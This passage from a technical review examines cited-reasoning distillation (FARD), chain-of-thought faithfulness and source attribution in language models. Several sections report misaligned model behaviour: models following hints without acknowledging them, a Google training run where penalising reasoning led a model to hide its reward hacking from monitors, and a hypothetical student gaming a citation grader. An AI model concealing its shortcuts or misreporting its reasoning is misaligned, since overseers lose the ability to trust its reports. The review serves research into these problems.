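| 8 | 4 × 24 = 96 bacon bits | 3, 4 | 4, 7 |
| 9 | 1/3 × 96 = 32 red bacon bits | 5, 8 | 5, 8 |

Steps 7 and 8 each cite a premise they don't need and omit the step that supplied one of their numbers. The answer is right, so a teacher's solution with the same mistakes would pass the filters. The penalty would then discourage the student from attending to step 6 when generating step 7, though the number of tomatoes appears only in step 6. Since the teacher learns the format from these examples, it may well repeat the mistake in its own solutions.

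Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, offer a rough guide to how often that might happen. They gave models finished solutions and asked which earlier statements each step depended on. On GSM8K problems, Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly newer version of FARD's teacher, had a precision of 81% and a recall of 98%. About one in five of the premises it named were unnecessary, but it rarely missed a necessary one. For FARD, an unnecessary citation is less harmful than a missing one, because it only exempts an irrelevant segment from the penalty, while a missing citation makes FARD penalise attention to something the step needs.

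However, FARD's teacher may be less accurate because it has to cite while still solving the problem, it samples at a high temperature, and Chu and colleagues used a compressed version of the model to save memory.

A stricter filter could check each step against its citations. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately when they checked a step against only its premises. A program can also follow the links between steps and their premises to distinguish an original mistake from "accumulation errors", steps that are valid in themselves but rest on an earlier mistake.

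Chu and colleagues tried a similar check on wrong solutions from their trained models. In one problem, a school year group has 53 boys, and 4 boys and 5 girls are absent. The student model calculates the number of boys present as 53 − 5 − 4 = 44 and cites the premise about absent girls. That citation makes the error easy to see, and another language model found and corrected it. Chu and colleagues did not use such checks to filter the training data.

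A correct answer can follow from faulty steps. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, identify this as a risk when developers train one model on another's solutions. Their method compares five solutions to the same problem and keeps the steps they share, on the theory that correct steps tend to recur while errors vary.

FARD's diversity filter tends to do the opposite. It removes solutions that resemble each other, so unusual ones are more likely to survive, and some of these may be unusual because they contain a bad step. However, Chu and colleagues found that replacing the filter with random selection made the students less accurate, so variety is useful. They did not measure the filter's effect on the citations.

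### Which habits the student keeps

A student could learn to cite carefully on its training problems and then return to its old habits on new ones. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, studied this question for ordinary reasoning distillation. They had three distilled models solve competition maths problems and graduate-level science questions. They then calculated how probable each sentence was according to the distilled model, its teacher and the original student before distillation. For a sentence of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, they used the geometric mean,

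$$P = \left( \prod_{k=1}^{n} p_k \right)^{1/n}.$$

Comparing the three values puts each sentence into one of four categories. The probabilities below are invented.

| Category | Original student | Teacher | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared: all three are close | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Teacher: the teacher's is much higher than the student's | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Student: the student's is much higher than the teacher's | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
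| Boosted: teacher and student are close, but distillation changed the probability | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

The distilled models produced teacher sentences on new problems, especially near the start, where they analysed the question and planned a solution. Correct answers generally contained more of these sentences than wrong ones. As a check, Liu, Yan and colleagues repeated the analysis with a model that had not been the teacher, and far fewer sentences appeared to come from it.

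Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. In the two smaller models, with seven and eight billion parameters, boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers than in right ones, so distillation had apparently reinforced some of the students' existing faults as well as their strengths.

These results make it plausible that a FARD student would keep using the cited format on new problems. They say much less about whether it would cite the right premises, because Liu, Yan and colleagues did not study cited rationales and their measure could easily miss a change in the citations. Suppose a step has 30 tokens, and the teacher gives the correct premise number a probability of 0.9 while the original student gives it 0.1. If they agree on every other token and the sentence scores 0.60 for the teacher, it scores

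$$0.60 \times \left( \frac{0.1}{0.9} \right)^{1/30} \approx 0.56$$

for the student. Liu, Yan and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.1 as negligible, so they could class the sentence as shared even though the two models disagree strongly about what to cite. A better test would compare the probabilities of the citation numbers alone, or check the citations in solutions to new problems.

Chu and colleagues did neither. They scored the students' answers, and came closest to assessing citations when they sorted 100 wrong solutions by type of error. Forty had reasoning errors, a category that includes using the wrong premises. On the tests outside mathematics, they also put worked examples of the cited format in the prompt, so the results don't show whether the students would have cited their premises on those tests without the examples.

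## Cited reasoning compared with ordinary chain-of-thought

Student models trained with FARD answered maths problems slightly more accurately than those trained on ordinary chains of thought. Chu and colleagues did not test whether the citations caused the difference. The cited format also makes solutions longer and suits some tasks better than others. In both formats, a model's written reasoning often leaves out something that influenced its answer.

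Earlier researchers combined step-by-step reasoning with citations to supplied documents. In 2024, Ji and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompts to improve the answers and citations of open models. The same year, Berchansky and colleagues introduced CoTAR, in which a model reasons about attribution at several levels of detail. FARD instead cites premises and earlier steps within a multi-step argument.

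### Accuracy against chain-of-thought distillation

Chu and colleagues compared FARD with three ways of distilling ordinary chains of thought from the same teacher, each using 70,000 to 74,000 solutions. The simplest trains the student directly on the teacher's solutions. SCoTD first filters the solutions for correctness. MCC-KD also trains the student to make similar predictions when it follows different solutions to the same problem. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems that each student answered correctly.

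| Training | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples in the prompt | 24.58 | 32.65 | 41.65 |
| Simple chain-of-thought distillation | 56.29 | 66.38 | 70.99 |
| SCoTD | 58.68 | 67.08 | 73.82 |
| MCC-KD | 58.85 | 70.51 | 76.35 |
| FARD | 61.58 | 72.57 | 77.54 |

FARD beat MCC-KD, the strongest alternative, by 2.73, 2.06 and 1.19 percentage points, or about two points on average. The paper's advertised 3.0% improvement is relative. It is the average of 4.6%, 2.9% and 1.6%, which are the three gains divided by MCC-KD's scores.

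The test has 1,319 problems, so the students solved about 36, 27 and 16 more. Each score is an average over three runs, but Chu and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied, which makes Mistral's small gain hard to judge. In FARD's favour, its students made only two passes through their training examples, compared with ten for MCC-KD's.

FARD also had the best average among the distillation methods on four other sets of maths problems, though not the highest score on every set. With LLaMA2-7B, it scored 75.77 on SingleEQ, a set of basic arithmetic problems, compared with 78.43 for MCC-KD. With Mistral, it scored 81.46 on ASDiv, a set of word problems, compared with 82.59. Its largest shortfall was outside mathematics, on a test of working out dates, where Mistral scored 52.46 before any distillation, 50.51 after FARD and 55.32 after SCoTD.

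Some of the paper's claims don't match its own tables:

- The text reports that the students outperformed their teacher on SingleEQ and came close to it on MultiArith, a set of problems that use the four basic operations. The table shows the reverse. All three students scored above 98 on MultiArith, where the teacher scored 97.16, but none beat the teacher's 85.82 on SingleEQ.
- The text claims improvements of 7.8%, 6.4% and 5.6% on three tests outside mathematics. These figures appear to compare FARD with MCC-KD, which was not the strongest alternative there. Against the best distillation method for each student, FARD's average was higher by 3.3, 1.2 and 0.7 percentage points.
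- The text describes FARD's students as losing less accuracy when somebody alters the GSM8K problems. That was true only of LLaMA2-13B. LLaMA2-7B lost 27.8% of its accuracy after FARD and 25.5% after MCC-KD, and Mistral lost about 21% after either.

The table gives MCC-KD's average on the four other maths sets as 76.31 for LLaMA2-7B, but the four listed scores average 75.25. If those scores are right, FARD led MCC-KD by 2.5 points instead of 1.4.

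### What produced the gains

Chu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows how many percentage points each student lost on GSM8K.

| Part removed | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity filter | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Sub-questions | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Attention penalty | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The diversity filter, which removes near-duplicate solutions and doesn't involve citations, mattered most. When random selection replaced it, FARD scored 59.5, 70.9 and 76.4, almost level with MCC-KD. But Chu and colleagues took the filter from the work that introduced MCC-KD, so MCC-KD probably benefited from variety too.

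SCoTD is a fairer comparison because its description mentions no diversity filter. Even without the filter, FARD beat SCoTD by 0.8, 3.8 and 2.6 points, so something else about FARD evidently helps, at least for the two stronger student models.

The attention penalty can account for only a little of that. Sub-questions also made a small difference on GSM8K, although removing them lowered scores by 1.4 to 2.8 points outside mathematics. That leaves the numbered list of premises and the citations as the main possible explanations. Listing premises could help even without citations, because the student has to restate every relevant number in the question before calculating.

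Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a test that removes only the citations, so the effect of the citations alone on accuracy is unknown. A program could easily delete the citation numbers from the 68,000 training solutions and leave everything else in place. The attention penalty could stay, because the program would already have built the dependency graphs from the original citations. Training students with and without the citations, and with and without the penalty, would separate the effect of writing a citation from the effect of attending to the right text.

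FARD trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the student model fixed. Increasing that set from 2.3% to 16% of LLaMA2-7B's weights raised its GSM8K score by 3.6 points. This is a larger effect than the citations had, even if they caused all of FARD's 2.7-point lead over MCC-KD.

### Longer solutions

Chu and colleagues report no output lengths, but their worked examples give a rough idea of how much text cited reasoning adds. One asks how many jellybeans are in a bag with 8 black beans, 2 more green beans than black ones, and 1 fewer orange bean than green ones. The three steps and the final answer take about 70 words, counting numbers and symbols. The premises and sub-questions add 47 words, which makes the solution about two-thirds longer, while the citations are only six numbers.

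Most of the extra length therefore comes from restating the question and announcing each step. A shorter format could number the sentences of the question and let the model cite them directly, as SelfCite does with supplied documents, but it might lose any benefit of restating the premises. An ordinary chain of thought can also be wordier than the steps in this example, so the real difference in length could be smaller.

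The overhead matters little for a schoolchild's maths problem, but it would matter more for a question with a 50-page contract attached. The model would have to select which of several hundred facts to list before working out which ones the answer required.

### Ease of checking

Citations let a reader see which numbers a step should contain. In another worked example, a step adds up a hairdresser's takings as $120 + $40 + $120 + $50 = $330 and cites one premise and three earlier results. A reader can look up those four items without searching the other six entries before the step. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models identified errors more accurately when they checked a step against only its premises, which suggests that the benefit is real.

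The evidence from FARD is much weaker. Chu and colleagues do not report how often a language model could correct their students' wrong solutions, or whether it would have done as well with an ordinary chain of thought. In the example about absent pupils, the faulty step mentions the absent girls before subtracting them from the number of boys, so a checker could spot the mistake without the citation.

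The error analysis also indicates which mistakes citations could expose. The table breaks down the 100 wrong LLaMA2-13B solutions that Chu and colleagues sorted.

| Error | Number of solutions |
|---|---|
| Flawed reasoning, such as using the wrong premise | 40 |
| Misunderstanding the question | 35 |
| Faulty arithmetic | 19 |
| Poor choice of sub-questions | 5 |
| Missing or incorrect premise | 1 |

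Citations should help most with flawed reasoning and less with arithmetic, which a calculator can check anyway. Checking every step against its premises may not reveal a misunderstanding, because each step can follow correctly while the whole solution answers a different question. The reader still has to compare the solution with the question. Chu and colleagues did not sort errors from students trained on ordinary chains of thought, so the table doesn't show whether citing premises prevented any kind of mistake.

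### Wrong citations

A wrong citation is an error that an ordinary chain of thought cannot contain. It can waste a reader's time or create false confidence, because a reader who checks only the cited premises may miss the one that matters.

Mukherjee and colleagues' figures for a model similar to FARD's teacher suggest how small errors add up. That model found 98% of the premises that steps depended on. If a solution has ten such links and the model finds each one independently, the chance that it finds all ten is

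$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82.$$

Nearly one solution in five would then lack at least one necessary link. A small student working on unfamiliar problems would probably do worse.

### Tasks that do not split into premises

GSM8K suits numbered premises because each problem states nearly everything the solver needs. Of the tests outside mathematics, the logic puzzles also suit them, because the question supplies all the premises needed to work out the order of a few objects. StrategyQA suits them less well because the model has to supply facts from memory to answer questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The table shows FARD's lead in percentage points over the best chain-of-thought distillation method for each student model.

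| Test | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 4.1 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| StrategyQA | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Dates | 0.6 | 0.2 | −4.8 |

FARD helped most with the logic puzzles, as one would expect if the format works best when the question already contains the premises. But three tests are too few to establish this pattern, and many of the date problems also state most of what the solver needs.

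Other tasks fit the format even less well. Someone choosing between two translations of a poem weighs many impressions together, and a list of premises would make the decision look tidier than it was. Long reasoning also involves false starts, and a model may need to go back and change an assumption after finding a contradiction. FARD's filter accepts only solutions in which every step rests on something earlier, and its worked examples contain no abandoned attempts, so students learn to present only the finished argument.

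### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A cited rationale is useful for finding contributing sources only if it includes whatever influenced the answer. Researchers have mostly studied whether reasoning meets this condition in ordinary chains of thought. They add a hint to a question, see whether the model changes its answer to match, and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and a third to an answer key obtained without permission. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. A hint that changes the answer is a contributing source, so a complete account of the reasoning would mention it.

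A judge model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint's influence in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. It was 79.4% when the hint was a supposed answer key but only 35.5% when the hint was the model's own supposed earlier answer.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second method, based mainly on keywords, put the overall rate at 82.6% and the rate for the professor's opinion at 97.3%, compared with the judge's 53.9%. The keyword method detected any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view. Models apparently often mentioned the opinion without presenting it as their reason. Similarly, a citation names a source but does not show how much the answer depended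 on it.

Differences in method also make studies hard to compare. Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged influential hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's rate in the newer study was 74.8%. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Readers who see only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, mentions of it appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93.0% of traces and no answers. A model that cites sources only in its answer would be putting its citations where these mentions were less common.

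### Incomplete reasoning and misleading reasoning

An omitted hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a short written explanation has to compress a very large computation, so it may be incomplete without being misleading. They tested three small models on three sets of questions, and the usual hint test classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful, meaning it did not reflect what determined the answer.

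They then ran two other tests on the failed cases. In the first, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and checked whether the answer changed. In many settings, it changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting it changed in as many as 60%. In the second, they trained the model to forget a single reasoning step, then checked whether it still gave the same answer without writing out its reasoning. For a Llama model with three billion parameters, at least half of the cases the test could assess contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

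These results show that reasoning can affect an answer even when it leaves out the hint, but a reader of that reasoning may still not learn why the model chose the answer. For example, if the hint is a professor's opinion, it might lead the model to invent a scientific argument, which then leads it to the professor's answer. The reader would see the argument but not the opinion that prompted it.

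Zaman and Srivastava also tried generating more than one explanation. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer in $n$ samples and mentions the hint in $c$ of them. The chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen samples mentions it is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With 16 samples, this figure reached almost 90% for Google's Gemma 3 when the hint was a professor's opinion. It stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra samples made little difference with less obvious hints, such as hidden labels.

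The high figure for Gemma 3 shows that the model can disclose the hint's influence, but not that it usually does. If 10 of 100 samples mention the hint, the formula gives 84% for 16 samples, yet a user who sees one explanation has only a 10% chance of learning about the hint. The result is still useful for researchers who can run the model many times.

The two positions are compatible. Young found influences that the reasoning did not acknowledge, while Zaman and Srivastava found that the stated reasoning could still matter. A cited rationale could likewise contain accurate links but omit an important source. Nobody has reported running the hint test on FARD. The test would show whether a student lists a persuasive hint among its premises or builds a tidy argument without it.

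Written reasoning may also come to cover less of what models do. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reposts a TechCrunch story about "recurrent depth", a technique that reportedly lets OpenAI's Astra model work outside the sequential thinking most reasoning models use. Citations between written steps could not describe any work the model does without writing it down.

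### Citations after reinforcement learning

Many current models learn to reason through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. This might also make them rely more on the sources they cite, since guessing earns less reward than careful reading. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested this by comparing three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, each with the model it was trained from. It measured post-rationalisation, in which a model cites a passage for a statement that did not come from that passage.

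The study made 12 comparisons, covering three agents and four datasets. In 11 of them, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. In the other, R-Search on the RAGTruth dataset, post-rationalisation increased by 3.0 points. Some of the uncertainty ranges were wide enough to include a modest improvement. For Search-R1 on one dataset, for example, the range ran from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2. Still, the results show no sign of a general benefit, and the training did not encourage one, because it rewarded correct answers without checking whether each sentence was drawn from the passage cited beside it.

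Rewarding a model directly for relying on its reasoning is also difficult. *Why2Speak* (2026) added a reward based on how much a model's decisions changed when its reasoning was altered, but this did not measurably make the reasoning more faithful. The study's explanation is that the model could come to depend on having some text in the reasoning section, regardless of its content. Three runs with the same accuracy reward also differed more from one another than runs with different rewards did, so an apparent improvement from a single run could easily be luck.

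A citation reward could fail in the same way. If deleting a cited passage changes the answer, the model may have needed the passage's content, or it may only have reacted to a gap in its input. Replacing the passage with unrelated text of the same length would help separate these explanations.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Training can also teach a model to stop disclosing what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details.

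During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggested reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning could have concluded that the model was behaving better when it was probably behaving worse.

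A similar run gives good evidence that the penalty was responsible. In that run, the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model's mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant. The main run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The model also still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

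Google's result is not evidence that FARD makes students conceal their reasoning, because FARD trains them differently. The student imitates a teacher's finished solutions, so it is never penalized for describing a shortcut it tried and never learns from such a penalty to leave shortcuts out. FARD's attention penalty acts on the model's internal computation and does not depend on whether a shortcut is described in the text.

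Imitation can still produce reasoning that hides what drove the answer. The student learns to write solutions that look careful, but it could be relying on a pattern in the question that it never mentions. Filtering the teacher's solutions could also leave the student with no examples of how to disclose a guess. FARD discards solutions with wrong answers or badly formed citations, and a developer might go on to discard those in which the teacher admits to guessing. The student would then see only confident, well-cited arguments.

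The risk would be closer to Google's if a developer trained a FARD student further with rewards for its written citations. Suppose a grader marks down any solution that cites an unreliable source, such as an unsupported hint in the question. The student could raise its score by ignoring the hint, as the developer wants, or by following the hint and citing a source that looks more reliable.

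## Whether the cited source is the one the model used

When a model cites from memory, the same weights produce the answer and the citation. Khalifa and colleagues argue that this makes the citation more faithful than one that depends on retrieval. A model can ignore the documents it retrieves and answer from its weights, and a search for evidence after the answer finds documents that happen to agree with it. Neither method can identify the source of knowledge stored in the weights.

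The argument assumes that a model learned a fact from the document it associates with that fact. Source-aware training does not ensure this, because it rewards the model for giving the identifier of a document that supports the answer, regardless of which documents made the answer probable. A person can learn the Moon's diameter at school and later cite an encyclopedia they know contains it. Similarly, a model could learn which titles contain which facts while its answers draw on other documents.

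### One fact in two documents

BioCite cannot reveal this problem because each of its facts appears in only one document. Suppose instead that two documents give Tampa as Nora Whitfield's birthplace. One is a biography with the identifier "cas-whi", and the other is a news article that has no identifier but appears many times in the training text. The model answers "Tampa" and cites "cas-whi". A researcher then retrains the model without one or both documents. The results below are hypothetical.

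| Training text | Probability of "Tampa" |
|---|---|
| Both documents | 0.90 |
| Without the biography | 0.88 |
| Without the article | 0.35 |
| Without either | 0.02 |

The biography is a supporting source, so any test of citation accuracy would count the citation as correct. But removing the biography lowers the probability by only 0.02, while removing the article lowers it by 0.55. So the article is the main contributing source, but the model could not have cited it.

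Removing one document at a time can also hide a document's contribution, because the other document may supply the same information. A Shapley value avoids this by averaging a document's effect over every order in which the documents could be added. The biography adds 0.33 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, for an average of 0.175. The article's average is 0.705. The two averages sum to 0.88, which is the full rise from 0.02 to 0.90. An exact calculation for $n$ documents requires $2^n$ versions of the training text, which is impossible for a real corpus.

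Active Indexing may already have produced cases like this, since it mostly taught the Qwen model which scientific paper to cite for answers it could already give. Some of those papers may have been in Qwen's original pretraining text, so they could still have contributed to the answers.

### Changing a fact in the retrieved passages

Researchers can test whether a model used the documents it was given without retraining the model. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, gave models factual questions, each with five retrieved passages, and asked for answers with citations. A program looked for a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. It replaced that number throughout the passages with a false one, and the model answered again. The claim counted as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated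 the original. The researchers discarded answers that gave neither number and questions that already contained the original.

In one case, the edited passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 but cited two of those passages. In another case, it followed the edited passages and answered that the first iPhone came out in 1967.

| Model | Claims from memory |
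|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% |

The four largest models gave citations for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages. A reader could not have told the two kinds of claim apart by looking for missing citations.

The percentages depend on how implausible the false number is. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 8.2% when the program moved dates by 18 to 40 years, the default. It fell to 4.6% with shifts of two to five years and rose to 16.3% with shifts of 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so the test partly measures resistance to false information.

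It may also miss claims that the model makes from memory in ordinary use, when the passages agree with that memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of its claims, yet it followed the edited passages rather than its memory in 191 of those cases. This doesn't show which source the model used before the edit, when both gave the same number.

Small editing mistakes can have large effects. An early version of the program changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. A separate problem is that in about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave the false number but objected that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these claims as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise that model's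 rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

All six models are small and well behind current ones, and the results cover only claims that contain a number. But the editing test requires only a model's answers, so researchers could also run it on the strongest commercial models.

### Why entailment checks did not help

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether the usual check could identify claims that came from memory. In this check, another model scores whether a passage entails (implies) a claim, and claims from memory should get low scores. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen claim from memory gets a lower score than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The main checker's AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, and three other checkers did little better.

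Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the check. The argument is sound for ordinary passages, but it does not explain this result, because the edited passages contradicted the remembered answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the number in the claim, while 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages did. Searching the cited passage for that number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checkers failed because they overlooked wrong numbers. A better checker would catch them, but it still could not tell whether a model had used an unedited passage that agreed with its memory.

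Among the methods that use the model's own probabilities, the best measured how much the passages changed the model's predictions at the disputed number, and averaged 0.79. Passage-level versions of the two parts of SelfCite's reward averaged 0.59 for the drop and 0.67 for the hold. Even the best method was not accurate enough to use for warnings, since at most 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. It mainly detected whether the model already knew the number. Among claims where Qwen2.5-7B did know it, its score fell from 0.78 to 0.65.

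### Telling the prompt from the weights

Deleting a passage from the prompt does not delete the same knowledge from the model's weights. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied how this affects four methods that score each passage's influence on an answer. They trained three open models on cybersecurity text, then gave them prompts that mixed passages from that text with unseen ones. When the researchers used the scores to predict which passages the models had seen in training, the best result was 52%, compared with 50% for random guessing. They warn against treating such scores as direct evidence, and name SelfCite's reward as an example.

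Their labels record whether a passage was in the training text, which is not quite the same as whether the model answered from memory. A model can use a familiar passage from the prompt, so the low scores may be partly due to the labels. But the problem remains that a low influence score can mean either that the passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, looked for a difference in a model's internal activations between answering from memory and answering from a passage. They first created examples in which the answer could come from only one of these sources. They chose a name from a Wikipedia passage and checked whether the model could supply it without the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so a correct answer had to come from memory.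 If it couldn't, they left the name in, so a correct answer had to come from the passage. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to distinguish the two cases.

The probe's F1 score, averaged over the two categories, reached 0.96 on the activations at the end of the name. A simple version scored about 0.92 at the start of the answer. It was at least 92% accurate on two other sets of questions. Classifiers given only the text scored about 0.66, so wording alone does not explain the result.

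The probe did worse when the correct answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage. The simple version scored 0.72, and a more complex one scored 0.54, close to chance. When the model could have used either source, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the passage. Brink and colleagues take this as evidence that models prefer the passage, but they had no independent label to check the probe against. Cases where either source could supply the answer matter most for citations, because a retrieved page often repeats something the model already knows. The probe also cannot identify which passage or training document the model used.

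### Training a model to report what changed its answer

A model can learn to identify contributing sources if its training examples come from removal tests. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called CREDIT that applies these tests to information in the prompt, such as a retrieved passage or a user's suggestion. The model ends each answer with a line stating what it relied on. To check this line, the researchers remove the information and sample four more answers. When the original answer matches the suggested one, they count the information as influential if at most one of the four new answers also matches. They count it as not influential if at least three match, because the model would probably have given that answer anyway. They leave out cases with two matches.

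They measured this ability with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential sources that the model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it doesn't. A model that always or never gives credit scores 0.5. On questions that included a user's suggestion, eleven leading models scored only 0.50 to 0.66. GPT-5.5 credited the suggestion in 55% of the cases where it influenced the answer and 23% of those where it did not. Most of the other models rarely gave credit.

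CREDIT leaves the model's reasoning and answer unchanged and corrects only the last line to match the removal test. Training on these corrected examples raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.86. A version that trained the model to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning scored 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50, which is chance, in the final line. Training on examples with shuffled labels also left the final line at chance, so the gain came from correct labels rather than from practice at writing such statements.

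The trained model still made mistakes in about one in six cases, mostly by mistaking agreement with a source for dependence on it. Training on users' suggestions alone also made it worse at judging other kinds of information. These results are still much better evidence for built-in attribution than a high citation score, because the labels are based on what changed the answer. Applying the same method to training documents would take far more computation, because each label would require retraining the model without a document.

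### Influence estimates

Influence functions, which Ley and colleagues used in testing PRISM, are meant to avoid retraining the model. They estimate from the finished model whether training on a document made an answer more likely.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used this approach to search the full training text of a model with eight billion weights. Retraining without each document was out of the question, so they checked the estimates with a cheaper test. They trained the finished model for one more step on a document and measured how much the probability of the answer changed:

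$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}; \theta') - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}; \theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the original set of weights and $\theta'$ the set after the extra step. Their influence method, TrackStar, was best at finding documents that raised this probability. A keyword search was better at finding documents that stated the fact.

Many influential documents supported an answer only indirectly. For the prompt "Carleton College is located in the following country", for example, text about other American colleges might make "USA" more likely without mentioning Carleton. A tool that looks for supporting sources would miss such text, while one that looks for contributing sources might return mostly that. Chang and colleagues found that supporting and contributing sources overlapped more as models grew and trained on more text. A weakness of their extra training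 step is that it measures the effect of training on a document again, rather than the effect of leaving it out of training.

Different attribution methods also give different answers. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods in four families, based on gradients, internal activations, text embeddings and shared words. They fine-tuned 35 models and had each method score 1,000 training documents. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between embeddings and shared words.

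Even within the gradient family, the influence function's full rankings had almost no correlation with those of simpler methods, although one method's choice between two documents largely predicted the other's. Schoenegger and Roth did not include retraining, so their results cannot establish which method is right. They warn that someone could choose whichever method supports their claim. A newspaper and an AI company in a dispute over payment would each have reason to do so.

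Influence estimates can still be useful for groups of examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used them to select training data linked to harmful behaviour, then trained models on it. Models trained on data with higher influence scores behaved more harmfully than those trained on data with lower scores. This supports using the estimates for large groups, but a citation has to identify one document.

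### Tracing answers to invented articles

FakeWiki, the collection of invented articles in *DataDignity*, gives researchers more control over where a model could have learned a fact. *DataDignity* continued pretraining nine open models on the 3,537 articles, then tested them with five short questions about each article.

The researchers created "anti-documents" to make it harder to find the article behind an answer by matching text. An anti-document keeps an article's subject and style but removes or changes the facts needed for the answers. If an article says that an invented bridge opened in 1904, its anti-document might describe the same bridge without that date. A method that matches only the topic would rank both highly. The researchers also reworded the questions, for example by adding irrelevant text or asking indirectly.

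The best text-matching method for each test put a correct document among its top ten in 37.3% of cases on average. A ranking model trained on answers and their known source documents raised this to 52.2%. The ranking model reached 77.2% on plain questions but only 17.7% on indirect ones.

These scores measure how well a method finds supporting sources. Each article had paraphrases and other versions with the same facts, and any of them counted as correct. The test therefore cannot show which version influenced the answer, even though the researchers controlled the training text. *DataDignity* cautions that a high rank does not definitively show that a source caused the answer.

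### Removal tests for each method

A collection like FakeWiki or BioCite would be good for testing citation from memory because it is small enough to train on repeatedly. Researchers could put each fact in two documents and vary how often each document appears and whether it has an identifier. They could then train 20 models, each on a random half of the documents, rather than retrain once per document, which would take thousands of runs. For each pair of documents, each of the four conditions in the Whitfield example would occur in about five runs. Researchers could then check whether each cited document raised the answer's probability more than the other document in its pair did. Chang and colleagues note that methods based on many such runs give some of the best influence estimates but require too much computation for full-scale pretraining.

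The table sets out a removal test for each kind of method, and the closest evidence from the experiments described so far.

| Method | Removal test | Closest evidence |
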